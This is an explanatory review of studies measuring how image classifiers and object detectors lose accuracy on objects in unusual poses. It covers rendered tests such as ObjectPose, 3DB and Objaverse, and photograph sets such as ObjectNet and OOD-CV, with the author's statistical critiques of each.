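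The gap probably overstates how much the two models share a weakness on unfamiliar orientations, because the two sets of poses also differ in the object's distance from the camera. The poses that Inception-v3 got right mostly show the object close up, while about half of the failing poses should lie in the far half of the depth range. YOLOv3 may have failed on many of the failing poses because the object was small or partly outside the frame. Limiting the first set to correct answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 probably widened the gap, since high-confidence poses are likely to be the clearest views. A stricter test would compare failures and successes at the same distance, with the whole object in the frame.

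The first set is also small, at 30 poses per object. YOLOv3 was right on 18 of the 30 school bus poses, so its true accuracy on such poses could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 77%. The 390 poses across all 13 objects are enough to show that the overall gap is not due to chance.

Transfer to YOLOv3 also does little to distinguish between the team's two explanations. COCO's photographs may well share ImageNet's pose bias. Redmon and Farhadi also pretrained YOLOv3's feature-extraction layers on ImageNet, so the detector is less independent of Inception-v3 than one might assume from its COCO labels.

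### Another test of YOLOv3

In *SADA*, Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem (2018) independently tested YOLOv3 on rendered objects and reported base rates alongside their transfer results. They placed 100 3D models from 12 categories, such as bus, chair and bicycle, one at a time in an urban scene. The object stayed centred in the picture while the program varied eight numbers: the camera's distance and two viewing angles, a lamp's two angles, and the object's three colour components. The camera did not roll, so the tests included nothing like a bus lying on its side.

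YOLOv3 failed on 37.1% of 240,000 such renders, where failure meant a confidence of 0.3 or less for the correct category. In a smaller random sample of 250 renders per category, it failed on 45.7%. Failure rates in the large set ranged from 8.6% for aeroplanes to 58.1% for trains. These figures are not comparable with the 75.5%, which covers only poses that another model had already misclassified, but they show that YOLOv3 could fail often on rendered objects that were neither off-centre nor rolled.

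The team then trained a generator, a network that proposes camera and lamp angles likely to make YOLOv3 fail on one 3D model, and tried those angles on another 3D model of the same category. This tests transfer between objects, with the detector held fixed. Angles learned on a detailed car made YOLOv3 fail on a simple car in 90.4% of renders, a gain of 20 points over the 70.4% failure rate with random angles. Angles learned on the simple car never made YOLOv3 fail on the detailed one, so they did worse than random angles, which caused failures in 26.0% of renders.

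The failure rates under random sampling also depend heavily on the 3D model. YOLOv3 failed almost three times as often on the simple car as on the detailed one under the same range of camera and lamp angles. Hamdi and colleagues found a similar difference for motorbikes, with failure rates of 53.2% on a simple model and 10.4% and 13.2% on two detailed ones. Alcorn and colleagues had only one 3D model per category, so a score such as 0.30% for the school bus partly reflects the particular bus model they used.

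### Rendered tests of newer detectors

There appears to be no repeat of the 2018 transfer test with a newer detector, so how many of these poses a current detector would miss remains unknown. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) dropped a variant of YOLOv3 from their experiments because they considered it no longer representative. They tested YOLOv8, YOLOv9 and three detectors based on transformers, a newer network design, on stop signs in a driving simulator. Fog and low sun reduced performance the most, and greater distance also reduced it. The study covered weather, light, obstructions and distance, but not signs turned to odd angles.

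*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) used a simulator to recreate an accident in Taiwan in which a Tesla hit an overturned truck. It placed an overturned truck in the lane of a simulated car running the driving system Apollo. Such a test can expose a dangerous failure, but it cannot give a failure rate over poses because it uses only one truck in one arrangement.

Open-vocabulary detectors look for whatever objects a user names in text, rather than a fixed list such as COCO's 80 categories. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to paint unusual objects into street scenes. Whether the detectors missed an object depended strongly on its position in the image, more than on what the object was. Broader vocabularies and larger training sets had evidently not removed the effect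 of position, one of the factors that the 2018 experiment did not separate from rotation.

Ge, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *BEHAVIOR Vision Suite*, came closer to testing pose. They rendered 268 short clips of indoor scenes in which the camera's pitch changed from looking up at an object to looking down at it, and ran three open-vocabulary models, including Grounding DINO, on the frames. The models generally did better when the camera looked down. The team found the same trends in a smaller set of real images. They suggest that large photo collections often show objects from above, but they did not test this pose-bias explanation by changing the training data. Because the camera tilted and the objects stayed upright, the clips cover only a small part of the range of poses that Alcorn and colleagues sampled.

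The most recent rendered test changes people's posture rather than rotating a rigid object. In *Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation*, Agarwal, Sekar and Vemula (2026) rendered 200 construction scenes with the same human figures in the same places, first standing and then in postures taken from images of real workers, some kneeling or bending. They tested YOLO11s, a small recent detector that they had further trained on 200 construction photographs. It found 54.6% of 968 standing figures, and changing their posture lowered that share by about 17 percentage points. Unlike the 2018 test, this one also scored the position of the bounding box, using the usual overlap rule.

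Agarwal and colleagues also separated the effect of posture from that of size. A crouching person looks shorter in a picture, so they selected 130 uncrowded figures that were fully in the frame and matched their heights. The gap in this group was 29 points at the original sizes. It fell to 18 points when they shrank the standing figures to the height of the others, and to 25 points when they enlarged the others instead. Smaller size therefore explained less than half of the gap. The results were weaker for OWLv2, an open-vocabulary detector with no extra training on construction photographs. Its loss over all 968 figures was 14.7 points, or 10.0 at matched height, but the result for the selected group was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

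Before changing any postures, the team replaced the original standing human models with new standing ones. The replacement alone raised YOLO11s's detection rate by about 17 points, about as much as the later change of posture lowered it.

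## Thirty-eight networks on one set of rotated objects: the ObjectPose study

The 2018 experiment could not show whether larger training sets or newer designs would help, because its classifiers were all trained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. In 2022 Abbas and Deny tested 38 networks on a single set of renders, which they named ObjectPose. Accuracy fell by 29.5 percentage points on average when they rotated the objects out of their upright poses. The best network lost 14.5 points and the worst lost 45.5.

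### One axis at a time

Abbas and Deny screened about 30 3D models from Sketchfab and kept 17, including a tank, a forklift, a rocking chair, a shopping cart and a hammerhead shark. They kept an object only if ResNet-50 labelled more than 90% of its near-upright renders correctly. ResNet-50 scored 93% on the near-upright renders of the final set, compared with 76.1% on ImageNet's own test photographs. All the other networks also did better on these renders than on ImageNet, so the renders' artificial look probably did not cause the errors on unusual poses.

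Each object sat in the centre of the picture at a fixed distance. The program turned it through a full circle about one axis in steps of 2°, which gave 180 images. Every object had three such turns, each repeated in front of three backgrounds: two photographs of a fitting scene and the plain grey from the 2018 experiment. The 17 objects therefore gave 17 × 3 × 3 × 180 = 27,540 images. The 1,683 images within 10° of upright served as the baseline, and the rest counted as unusual poses.

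The team left out rotations that produce only familiar views. For example, yawing a truck only shows its other sides, so they rolled it from two starting views and pitched it once. The test therefore concentrates on the views that pose bias should make hard to recognize.

The resulting numbers are drops from each network's own upright score, not failure rates. A network that scores 93% upright and loses 29.5 points is wrong on 36.5% of the unusual poses. The two measures are easy to confuse. Ollikka and colleagues, who later ran the human comparison that Abbas and Deny had called for, cite the best network's 14.5-point drop as the share of random poses it failed on.

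### Training data, network size and design

The 38 networks had between 22 million and 645 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Their training datasets ranged from about a million to 3.6 billion images. Some were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image. Others were transformers, which cut the image into patches and compute how each patch relates to the others. Most had trained on human labels, but some had first trained without labels, for example by filling in hidden patches.

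These design differences had little effect on the results. Networks trained only on the standard ImageNet set had similarly low accuracy, whatever their type. Networks also trained on the full ImageNet collection of 14 million images did better. The two most accurate families were trained on far more data. Noisy Student used 300 million images with partly unreliable labels, and SWAG used 3.6 billion Instagram pictures labelled by their hashtags.

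A large training set helped much less if the network was small. Two versions of Noisy Student were trained on the same 300 million images. The version with 480 million parameters was the best of all 38 networks, while the version with 66 million did only as well as many networks trained on the full ImageNet collection.

CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, appears to be an exception to the benefit of more training data. It had trained on 400 million image-caption pairs but did worse on unusual poses than the other networks with very large training sets. Abbas and Deny point out that CLIP, unlike those networks, had no final round of training on ImageNet's categories. CLIP's small size could also be a reason, since the three versions they tested had only 25 to 86 million parameters.

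CLIP picks a label by comparing the image with sentences such as "a photo of a tank". Abbas and Deny tried 12 sentences that described the object as flipped, rotated or upside-down. These sentences gave slightly higher accuracy on unusual poses than the 80 general sentences they normally used, but lower accuracy on upright objects.

SWAG had 12 times as many training images as Noisy Student but did not beat it. The authors suggest that the training procedure explains this, since Noisy Student's training images included randomly rotated and sheared copies while SWAG's were only cropped and flipped. But their abstract lists such alterations among the choices that hardly mattered. Off-the-shelf networks differ in many ways at once, so the comparison cannot separate the causes.

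*On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) had earlier tested the effect of training data more cleanly. It compared networks of the same design trained on collections of different sizes, testing them on cut-out objects pasted onto plain backgrounds. Networks trained on larger collections were less sensitive to an object's rotation, position and size. The rotation result covers only in-plane rotation, because a cut-out always shows the same side of the object.

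### Matched pairs in a virtual kitchen

Networks that are otherwise matched give better evidence about the effect of design. In *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022) compared five versions of ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, with five versions of Swin, a transformer. The two networks in each pair had the same training data, almost the same number of parameters, and ImageNet scores within one point of each other.

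The 272,000 test images, called the Naturalistic Variation Object Dataset, show 92 household objects in a simulated kitchen under 27 kinds of lighting. The program changed one factor at a time: the object's yaw, the camera's height, the camera's position around the object, the object's size, or how much another object hid it.

| Parameters | Training photographs | ConvNeXt | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
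| 28 million | standard ImageNet | 46.7% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | standard ImageNet | 50.0% | 42.9% |
| about 89 million | standard ImageNet | 50.2% | 45.2% |
| about 89 million | full ImageNet | 58.9% | 56.6% |
| about 198 million | full ImageNet | 67.6% | 61.4% |

*Share of all the kitchen images for which the right label was among the network's five highest-scoring ones. The looser scoring helps because every scene contains a dining table, which is itself an ImageNet category.*

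ConvNeXt led in every pair, by 2 to 7 points, so design has some effect. But training on full ImageNet instead of the standard set, with network size fixed, added 9 points for ConvNeXt and 11 for Swin. Tripling the parameters on the standard set added only about 4. As with Noisy Student, size seems to help mainly when there is enough data.

These totals mix all five factors, and they also depend on how well a network copes with simulated images in general. To isolate the effect of the view, Ruiz and colleagues counted only objects that a network had recognised in an easy reference view:

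$$C(\theta) = \frac{\text{number right in both the reference view and view } \theta}{\text{number right in the reference view}}$$

When the camera moved from its reference position, 45° above the horizontal, to directly overhead, the best network kept about 73% of its correct answers. ConvNeXt kept more of its correct answers than Swin in views from above and, on average, in views from different sides. Swin did better when another object hid much of the target.

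The team also trained every network further on the same simulated objects, always in their ordinary view under bright light. The networks still lost accuracy when the objects turned, with similar differences between ConvNeXt and Swin. The further training should have mostly accustomed the networks to simulated images, so the unfamiliar view itself probably caused much of the loss. The poses were mild compared with those in ObjectPose, since no object ever lay on its side or stood upside down.

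### Why a quarter turn is the hardest

Every network in ObjectPose was least accurate when objects were rotated 90° from upright. At that angle, the best version of Noisy Student labelled a tank "shield" and a cannon "harp" or "guillotine". Abbas and Deny do not explain why accuracy is lower at 90° than at 180°, but the reason may be which parts of the object are visible. A truck seen from the side and rolled by 90° shows only its roof or underside, while one rolled by 180° shows its other side upside down, with the wheels and cab in view again.

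Some objects remained recognisable in almost any pose. A separate test combined ten roll angles with ten pitch angles, giving 100 poses per object, and the same network labelled the forklift correctly in all 100. It confused the mountain bike with a unicycle or a tricycle in some poses.

Abbas and Deny tested which kind of rotation causes the errors. They compared out-of-plane rotation, the main ObjectPose condition, with in-plane rotation, which keeps the same face of the object in view. The background stayed upright in both. They also tested image rotation, which turns the whole picture, including the background.

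Most networks did only slightly worse on out-of-plane than on in-plane rotation. Hidden sides are therefore only part of the difficulty, and a familiar side at an odd angle already causes many errors. The two conditions may also overlap, because the study counts every rotation about the object's own axes as out-of-plane. Pitching a truck seen from the side, for example, rotates it mostly within the image plane.

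The difference was clearer in the best networks, which coped better with in-plane and image rotation than with out-of-plane rotation across the whole range of angles. The two Noisy Student networks were especially accurate on rotated images, probably because they had been trained on rotated images, but they still lost accuracy under in-plane and out-of-plane rotation. Training on rotated photographs doesn't show a network new sides of an object. It also doesn't show a tilted truck on a level road, because rotating the photograph tilts the road too.

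The results in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation* (2022) fit this account. The networks tested were largely robust to changes in an object's position and in the colour of the light, which a program can imitate by shifting or recolouring a photograph. They lost considerable accuracy when the object's pose, size or background changed, which is hard to imitate without a 3D model.

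### How the background affects accuracy

Comparing in-plane rotation with image rotation also shows the background's effect, because the object looks the same in both and only the background differs. The weaker networks did better when the background stayed upright, while the best ones, including Noisy Student and SWAG, did better when it turned with the object.

Abbas and Deny conclude that the weaker networks rely on an upright background as a cue, while a mismatch between object and background hurts the best networks. Training on rotated images could also explain Noisy Student's result, but not SWAG's, because SWAG had no such training.

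Two further tests support the conclusion about the weaker networks. Their accuracy on turned objects fell when plain grey replaced the scenery, and their accuracy on upright objects fell when only the background was turned. The evidence for the best networks is mixed. Their accuracy on turned objects rose with a plain grey background, as the mismatch explanation predicts, but turning the background behind an upright object did not affect their accuracy, even though this also creates a mismatch. Perhaps the scenery misleads these networks only when the object is hard to recognise.

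The result is also relevant to the 2018 experiment, which used plain grey backgrounds throughout. Inception-v3 had been trained only on standard ImageNet, so it probably belongs with the weaker networks, and the missing scenery may have reduced its accuracy somewhat.

### Combining rotation with a change of size

Abbas and Deny also tested combinations of changes, since objects in real scenes seldom vary in only one way. All the images had a plain grey background. Turning the objects randomly about all three axes lowered accuracy by 6 to 16.5 percentage points more than turning them about one axis. Shrinking upright objects, down to the smallest size the researchers could recognise, severely reduced the accuracy of most networks but only slightly affected the best. With random rotation and shrinking together, accuracy was 24.5 to 78.2 points below the upright score, and the best network was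 right 75% of the time.

A simple rule predicted the combined result well for most networks. If a network's accuracy is a when objects only shrink and b when they only rotate, its accuracy under both changes is about

$$P(\text{correct under both}) \approx a \times b$$

A hypothetical network is right on 95% of upright objects, 80% of shrunken ones and 60% of rotated ones. The rule predicts an accuracy of 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48 on objects that are both shrunken and rotated. That is a loss of 47 points, compared with 15 for shrinking alone and 35 for rotation alone. Two changes whose effects seem tolerable separately can therefore make a system wrong about half the time when combined.

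The rule assumes that the two changes cause errors independently. It needs a small correction because the 5% of objects that the network gets wrong upright lower both a and b. Dividing by the upright accuracy counts those errors only once, giving 0.48 / 0.95, or about 0.51. The rule can be further off when the same objects are vulnerable to both changes. If the network classifies half the objects correctly under either change or both together, and gets the other half wrong under each, then a and b are both 0.5. Accuracy under both changes is also 0.5, but the rule gives 0.25.

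### From a drop of 29.5 points to a 97% failure rate

Abbas and Deny's average drop is much smaller than the 97% from 2018, but the 2018 experiment combined changes that ObjectPose mostly tested one at a time. Its objects turned about all three axes, varied widely in distance, and could lie anywhere in the frame.

ObjectPose's combined condition already covers much of the gap. A network that loses 78.2 points can be right at most 21.8% of the time. Off-centre placement is still missing, and the 2018 sensitivity test gives a rough idea of its cost. Inception-v3 kept its correct label in 58% of cases after a random change of left–right position and in 51% after a random change of up–down position. Multiplying the three figures gives

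$$0.218 \times 0.58 \times 0.51 \approx 0.064$$

or about 6%, in the same region as Inception-v3's median of 3.09% and mean of 7.1%. The calculation mixes different networks and objects, so the close match is partly luck. It does show that the two studies are compatible.

The product rule fails when extended to all six pose numbers. Alcorn and colleagues measured how often a correct label stayed correct after a random change in each number. Multiplying the six rates predicts an accuracy of about 0.06%, which is about 50 times too low. One reason is that rotations can cancel each other out, as when three half-turns bring a bus back to upright. Another is that the test started from random poses, many of which were probably already close to failure, so the measured rates are too low for an object that starts upright.

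Other differences also made the 2018 test harder. ObjectPose used single-axis turns in steps of 2°, so about 12% of its unusual poses lie within 30° of the starting pose. Only about 4% of the poses sampled in 2018 left the object's vertical axis within 30° of upright. Eight vehicles scored below 1% in 2018, most of them vans and cars with near-duplicate labels. Of these eight, only the jeep appears in ObjectPose.

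### Twelve random views of 47,000 objects

Seventeen objects are a small sample. Abbas and Deny noted that training on unusual poses would need a very large library of good 3D models, which did not exist then. The same year, *Objaverse* (Deitke, Schwenk and colleagues, 2022) released more than 800,000 models. For a pose test, Deitke, Schwenk and colleagues sorted about 47,000 of them into 1,156 categories and rendered each model in 12 random orientations against a plain grey background.

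They ran seven CLIP-type networks on the renders and reported top-1 accuracy over all views and the share of objects that each network labelled correctly in at least one of the 12 views. The second score was meant to stand in for accuracy in a canonical pose.

| Network | Image-caption pairs | Right on a random view | Right on at least 1 of 12 | Views right, per object recognised at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
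| RN50 | 400 million (OpenAI) | 21.4% | 43.9% | 49% |
| ViT-L/14 | 400 million (OpenAI) | 29.1% | 52.3% | 56% |
| ViT-B/32 | 400 million (LAION) | 24.1% | 46.9% | 51% |
| ViT-L/14 | 400 million (LAION) | 30.6% | 50.5% | 61% |
| ViT-B/32 | 2 billion (LAION) | 27.0% | 50.3% | 54% |
| ViT-L/14 | 2 billion (LAION) | 32.9% | 52.1% | 63% |
| ViT-H/14 | 2 billion (LAION) | 32.3% | 50.1% | 64% |

*The last column divides the third by the fourth.*

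Deitke and colleagues attribute the gap between the two scores, 17.8 to 23.3 points, to unusual orientations. The second score only loosely approximates accuracy on a canonical pose, because a network gets 12 chances to be right by luck and none of the 12 random views has to be upright.

Luck was not the main influence, however, because RN50's correct answers were concentrated on certain objects. If it had a 21.4% chance of being right on every view regardless of the object, it would have been right at least once for 1 − 0.786¹², or 94%, of the objects. It was right at least once for only 43.9%, so it failed on every view of more than half the objects. Pose alone probably cannot explain these failures, because many of the more than one thousand category labels are close to one another, and the workers who checked the categories could read each model's name as well as look at it.

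The last column excludes unrecognised objects. For objects a network could recognise at all, it was still wrong in 36 to 51% of random views. This is close to the ObjectPose result, where the average single-axis drop plus the extra drop from three-axis rotation is 35 to 46 points.

In the table, training the same network design on five times as many image-caption pairs raised accuracy on random views by 2 to 3 points. Switching from ViT-B/32 to the larger ViT-L/14 on the same data raised it by about 6 points. More captioned photographs from the web may help only a little because people take most of them from the usual angles too.

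### Filmed objects in CO3D

All these results come from renders. To test real objects, Abbas and Deny used CO3D (Common Objects in 3D), a collection of videos that paid workers filmed while walking in a full circle around objects they had at hand. The team took 1,000 frames from each of ten categories, including toilets, toasters, bicycles and bananas, and removed videos whose objects did not fit ImageNet's definition of the category, such as sofas labeled "bench".

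The ObjectPose study compared accuracy on these frames with accuracy on the same categories in ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet. Accuracy on the frames was 5.2 points lower on average. The networks had already lost 10.4 points from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, where most objects appear in their usual views. Four networks with very large training sets, two of them versions of CLIP, did almost as well on the filmed objects as on ImageNetV2.

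Abbas and Deny suggest that the drop was small because the workers may not have captured all the odd views that a renderer can produce. Someone who walks around a toilet sees its back, but never sees it upside down. The frames also differ from ImageNetV2's photographs in camera, lighting and setting, so the view may not account for the whole 5.2-point drop. CLIP's accuracy held up on CO3D but dropped on ObjectPose, which shows that a test like this reveals little about stranger poses.

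An average over a full circle of views can also hide the difficult ones. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) separated the common, stable views in CO3D from rare and ambiguous ones. It trained simple classifiers on the outputs of three networks, CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP, and tested them on objects held out from training. For all three networks, accuracy was significantly lower on the rare and ambiguous views.

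## Photographs of real objects in odd positions: ObjectNet and other checks on the renders

The objects in the CO3D videos mostly stood upright, so the videos cannot show whether models that fail on renders of tilted and overturned objects also fail on photographs of them. Testing this requires photographs of real objects in odd positions, ideally with a matching render of each scene.

### Renders rebuilt from photographs

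Alcorn and colleagues checked whether Inception-v3 gives a render the same label as a photograph of the same object in the same pose. They gathered 17 extra 3D models whose exact real counterparts appear in internet photographs, such as a 2014 Mercedes-Benz coupé. They erased the object from each photograph, filled the gap with matching background, and placed the 3D model there in the same pose. Inception-v3 gave both images the same top label in 40 of the 56 pairs (71.43%).

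That agreement is far above chance for 1,000 labels, even though the team used the cruder differentiable renderer for these pairs. But the two images in each pair share a background, which may have raised the agreement. Searching for a car by make, model and year also presumably returns mostly ordinary views. The pairs suggest that the classifier responds similarly to renders and photographs in general, but they hardly test odd poses.

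A second check started from 150 internet photographs that Inception-v3 had misclassified, five for each of the 30 objects in the main experiment. The team rebuilt each photograph as a render. Inception-v3 also misclassified 98.3% of the renders based on photographs that looked unlike ImageNet's pictures, but it correctly labelled about 45% of those based on photographs that looked like ordinary ImageNet pictures.

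The 98.3% figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. Inception-v3 misclassified about 93% of all the random renders in the main experiment, so it would probably have misclassified most renders of odd poses whether or not it had also misclassified the matching photographs. Photographs of odd poses that it classified correctly would have provided a control, but the team selected only photographs that it misclassified.

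The 45% is some evidence that poor rendering did not cause the errors. Inception-v3 had failed on every one of those ordinary-looking photographs, yet it recognised almost half of the renders, and Alcorn and colleagues concluded that their 3D models were easier to recognise than the real objects. The selection of photographs weakens this conclusion as well. When photographs are chosen because a classifier failed on them, it will do better on average on almost any second picture of the same scene, since some of the original failures were due to chance.

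The team also filmed a real mobile phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella. Inception-v3 recognised all four in canonical poses but misclassified them in frames taken from strange angles. These frames and the 150 photographs show that such failures also occur outside a renderer, but not how often they occur, because the team selected images that the classifier got wrong.

### Photographs rebuilt from renders

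In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) worked in the opposite direction and included cases the classifier got right. 3DB is a program that renders objects under many conditions and records where a model fails. The team obtained 3D models of a real studio room and of real objects, including a bowl, a mug, a sandal, a hammer and a drill. They rendered the objects in the virtual room in a range of realistic poses and positions, and ran the renders through ResNet-18, a small classifier trained on ImageNet.

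For each object, the researchers chose five renders that ResNet-18 had labelled correctly and five it had got wrong. They then photographed the real object in the real room, using a phone app they had written to line it up with the render. In 85% of cases, ResNet-18 was either right on both the render and the photograph or wrong on both.

The equal split makes this figure much easier to interpret than the 98.3%. If the renders had no predictive value, the agreement would be 50%, however often the classifier failed on the photographs. The 85% is the average of two rates:

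$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{photo fails} \mid \text{render fails}) + P(\text{photo right} \mid \text{render right})\big] = 0.85$$

The two rates therefore add up to 1.70, and it follows that

$$P(\text{photo fails} \mid \text{render fails}) - P(\text{photo fails} \mid \text{render right}) = 0.70$$

A photograph was 70 percentage points more likely to fail if its render had failed than if it had not. The corresponding gap for errors transferring from Inception-v3 to YOLOv3 was 56.5 points. Switching from a render to a photograph apparently changed the outcome less than switching models, although the two experiments used different objects and poses.

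The agreement concerns only whether a label was right, so a render and its photograph could have received different wrong labels. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as the hammer and the drill, perhaps because shiny surfaces are hard to render. The study covered only one room, one classifier and objects that a person can lift. Position and orientation varied together, so some failures may have had little to do with rotation.

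Another 3DB experiment, run only in simulation, suggests one way a change of view can cause an error. ResNet-18 was less accurate on the mug when its inside was visible. Leclerc and colleagues noticed that mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee, so they filled the virtual mug with various mixtures of coffee, milk and water. The predicted label stayed the same across all the mixtures at only 20.7% of viewpoints, and the model was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee. The lower accuracy on views into an empty mug may therefore be partly due to the missing coffee rather than the angle.

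### How workers made ObjectNet

Ten photographs per object are too few to measure how much accuracy classifiers lose on real objects in general. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) collected 50,000 photographs by paying online workers to photograph household objects in their own homes, in positions that a program assigned at random.

A worker picked an available object from a list of ten. The list described most objects only in words, because a picture might have led workers to choose a typical example. The worker's phone then showed a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, and an animation that turned the box from its usual position to the assigned one. The worker took the object to the assigned room, turned it to match the box, and photographed it from the assigned direction, with the box on the phone's screen throughout.

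The program chose among 50 rotations, three camera directions (from above, from the side and at 45°) and four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom and bathroom). Workers could match a rotation to within about 20°. They had no instructions for keeping an object in place, so some propped it up and others held it. About half of the 95,824 photographs the team received were discarded, often because a worker who didn't have the object had photographed a picture of it on a screen.

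ObjectNet has 313 categories, of which 113 also exist in ImageNet. Barbu and colleagues tested six ImageNet classifiers, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), on those 113. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on the same categories in ImageNet. The newer networks did better on both datasets, but the gap stayed about the same.

The ObjectNet results are strong evidence that classifiers of that period did much worse on photographs taken under less typical conditions. They don't directly confirm the 2018 result, because ObjectNet contains no cars, vans or buses. It shares only a few items with the 30 traffic objects, such as umbrellas, jeans and backpacks.

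The general look of the photographs could also have contributed, since workers took them with phones in ordinary homes. To test this, Barbu and colleagues retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of ObjectNet's photographs. Accuracy rose from 29% to 39% with eight photographs per category and to 50% with 64. On 11 other image collections, eight photographs per category had raised accuracy by about 37 points on average. They concluded that the difficulty lies in the varied rotations, viewpoints and backgrounds. But retraining one layer cannot change what the earlier layers extract from an image, so the test doesn't rule out other causes.

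### How much of the ObjectNet drop comes from rotation

Barbu and colleagues broke down ResNet-152's accuracy by rotation, viewpoint and background. For each category, they ranked the conditions from best to worst, then averaged these rankings over all categories. The gap between the best and worst conditions was 20 points for rotation and 15 for both viewpoint and background.

Ranking the conditions separately for each category inflates these gaps. Even if the room made no difference at all, one of the four rooms would come out best in each category by luck, and another worst. The 113 shared categories have about 164 photographs each, or 41 per room. For a classifier that is right 29% of the time in every room, the expected gap between the best and the worst room is roughly

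$$2.06 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.29 \times 0.71}{41}} \approx 0.15$$

where the square root is the typical chance error in one room's score, and 2.06 is the average distance between the highest and lowest of four random draws, measured in such errors. Luck alone would therefore produce a gap of about 15 points, as large as the one reported for background. The same calculation for three viewpoints gives about 10 points, compared with the reported 15. Both estimates would be a point or two lower if they allowed for some categories being much easier than others.

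Each category has only about three photographs for each of the 50 rotations. With so few, the best rotation would often score 100% and the worst 0% by chance alone. The reported 20-point difference presumably comes from broader groups of rotations, but without knowing the size of those groups, we can't separate the effect of rotation from chance.

The paper also reports that accuracy mostly returns to its ImageNet level if one keeps only the better-performing conditions. In the published NeurIPS 2019 reviews of the paper, one reviewer took this as evidence against other explanations, such as lighting. But choosing conditions by their scores also favors those that scored well by chance. A fairer test would pick the best conditions using half of the photographs and measure accuracy on the other half.

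Accuracy drops by 40 to 45 points on ObjectNet, but the published breakdown does not show how much of that drop is due to rotation.

### Clutter and the size of the object

*Contemplating Real-World Object Classification* (Borji, 2021) argued that part of the accuracy drop on ObjectNet comes from clutter. ObjectNet's photographs often show several objects. If a worker photographs a banana next to a toaster, the label "toaster" counts as an error even though the toaster is in the picture.

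To measure the effect, Borji drew a box around the intended object in each of the 18,574 photographs in the 113 shared categories. He ran six classifiers on the boxed areas alone, and their accuracy was 20 to 30 percentage points higher than on the full photographs. For bananas, accuracy rose from 26.88% to 70.3%.

Measured against Barbu and colleagues' published scores, the improvement was only 10 to 15 points, because Borji's scores on the full photographs were lower than theirs. He suggests that they may have combined predictions from several altered copies of each photograph. On this comparison, about 25 to 35 points of the original 40-to-45-point gap remain. Borji estimates that even if boxing the objects added 30 points to the original team's best results, the gap would still be at least 15 points.

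Cropping a photograph also makes the object larger in the classifier's input, because the program resizes every image to the same number of pixels. Some of the improvement may come from this larger size rather than from removing clutter. Leclerc and colleagues did find evidence that clutter has a separate effect. When they placed the virtual mug in 408 simulated surroundings, ResNet-18 misclassified it more often against backgrounds with more edges.

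Factors other than pose also account for some of the points that remain after cropping. While drawing the boxes, Borji found wrong labels, dim lighting, unusual examples and many objects partly hidden by the hands holding them. The hands are partly a side effect of the design, since a worker has to hold a hammer or prop it up to photograph it standing on end. In a small trial by Barbu and colleagues, though, seven people identified about 95% of the objects, so most of the photographs contained enough information to identify the object.

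In *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection*, Borji (2022) later ran two COCO-trained detectors on 5,875 of the boxed photographs. He scored them by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses objects, reports objects that are not there, or draws its boxes badly. EfficientDet scored 51.2 on COCO and 23.9 on ObjectNet, and DetectoRS scored 49.1 and 20.3.

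Small objects cannot explain the lower scores, since nearly all the objects in these photographs are large by COCO's definition. On large objects alone, EfficientDet's score fell even further, from 64.8 to 24.7. But the test was also harsher than COCO's because each photograph had only one boxed object. If a detector also found a second chair in the room, the scoring probably counted it as a mistake.

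### ObjectNet and newer networks

Image networks have improved a great deal since 2019. *Xray-Visual Models* describes a 2026 network that reaches 89.3% on ImageNet after training a final layer, compared with 77.45% for Inception-v3. Developers still use ObjectNet. *Perception Encoder* (2025) compares scores on all ObjectNet categories with scores on the usual smaller set, to remove a bias in the smaller set.

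A high ObjectNet score from a current network would not prove that it can recognize objects in every pose. The score averages over easy and hard rotations, and it also rises if the network handles clutter or unusual backgrounds better. Some of the test photographs may also have been in the training data of networks trained on billions of web images. Barbu and colleagues anticipated this problem and put a one-pixel red border around every photograph so that others can search a training collection for copies. Testers must remove the border before running a model.

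### OOD-CV and the effect of pose alone

To separate pose from the other causes, researchers need photographs in which only the pose is unusual. *OOD-CV* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2021) provided such a collection, and *OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) enlarged it. The collection covers ten categories: aeroplane, bicycle, boat, bus, car, chair, dining table, motorbike, sofa and train.

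The teams split existing photographs with known 3D object poses so that no pose appeared in both the training and test sets. They added photographs from internet searches and discarded any in which another factor, such as texture or weather, was also unusual. They did the same for unusual shapes, textures, surroundings ("context") and weather. For the second version, they also pasted people, animals and plants over 40 to 60% of an object to test partial occlusion. This version's pose test has 1,426 images.

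The classifiers received only the boxed object, so most of Borji's objection about clutter does not apply to them. The detectors, Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, had to find the object in the whole photograph, and their scores are average precision over all categories.

| What was unusual | ResNet-50, first version | ResNet-50, second version | Faster R-CNN, second version | RetinaNet, second version |
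|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.2% | 83.9% | 40.6 | 43.9 |
| Pose | 73.8% | 76.1% | 30.4 | 33.4 |
| Shape | 73.2% | 68.7% | 34.9 | 39.2 |
| Texture | 76.2% | 67.6% | 34.6 | 37.4 |
| Context | 78.7% | 65.1% | 27.0 | 27.8 |
| Weather | 69.2% | 71.5% | 28.3 | 31.3 |
| Partial occlusion | not tested | 58.5% | 10.0 | 16.8 |

*Top-1 accuracy for the classifier and average precision for the detectors in the two versions of OOD-CV.*

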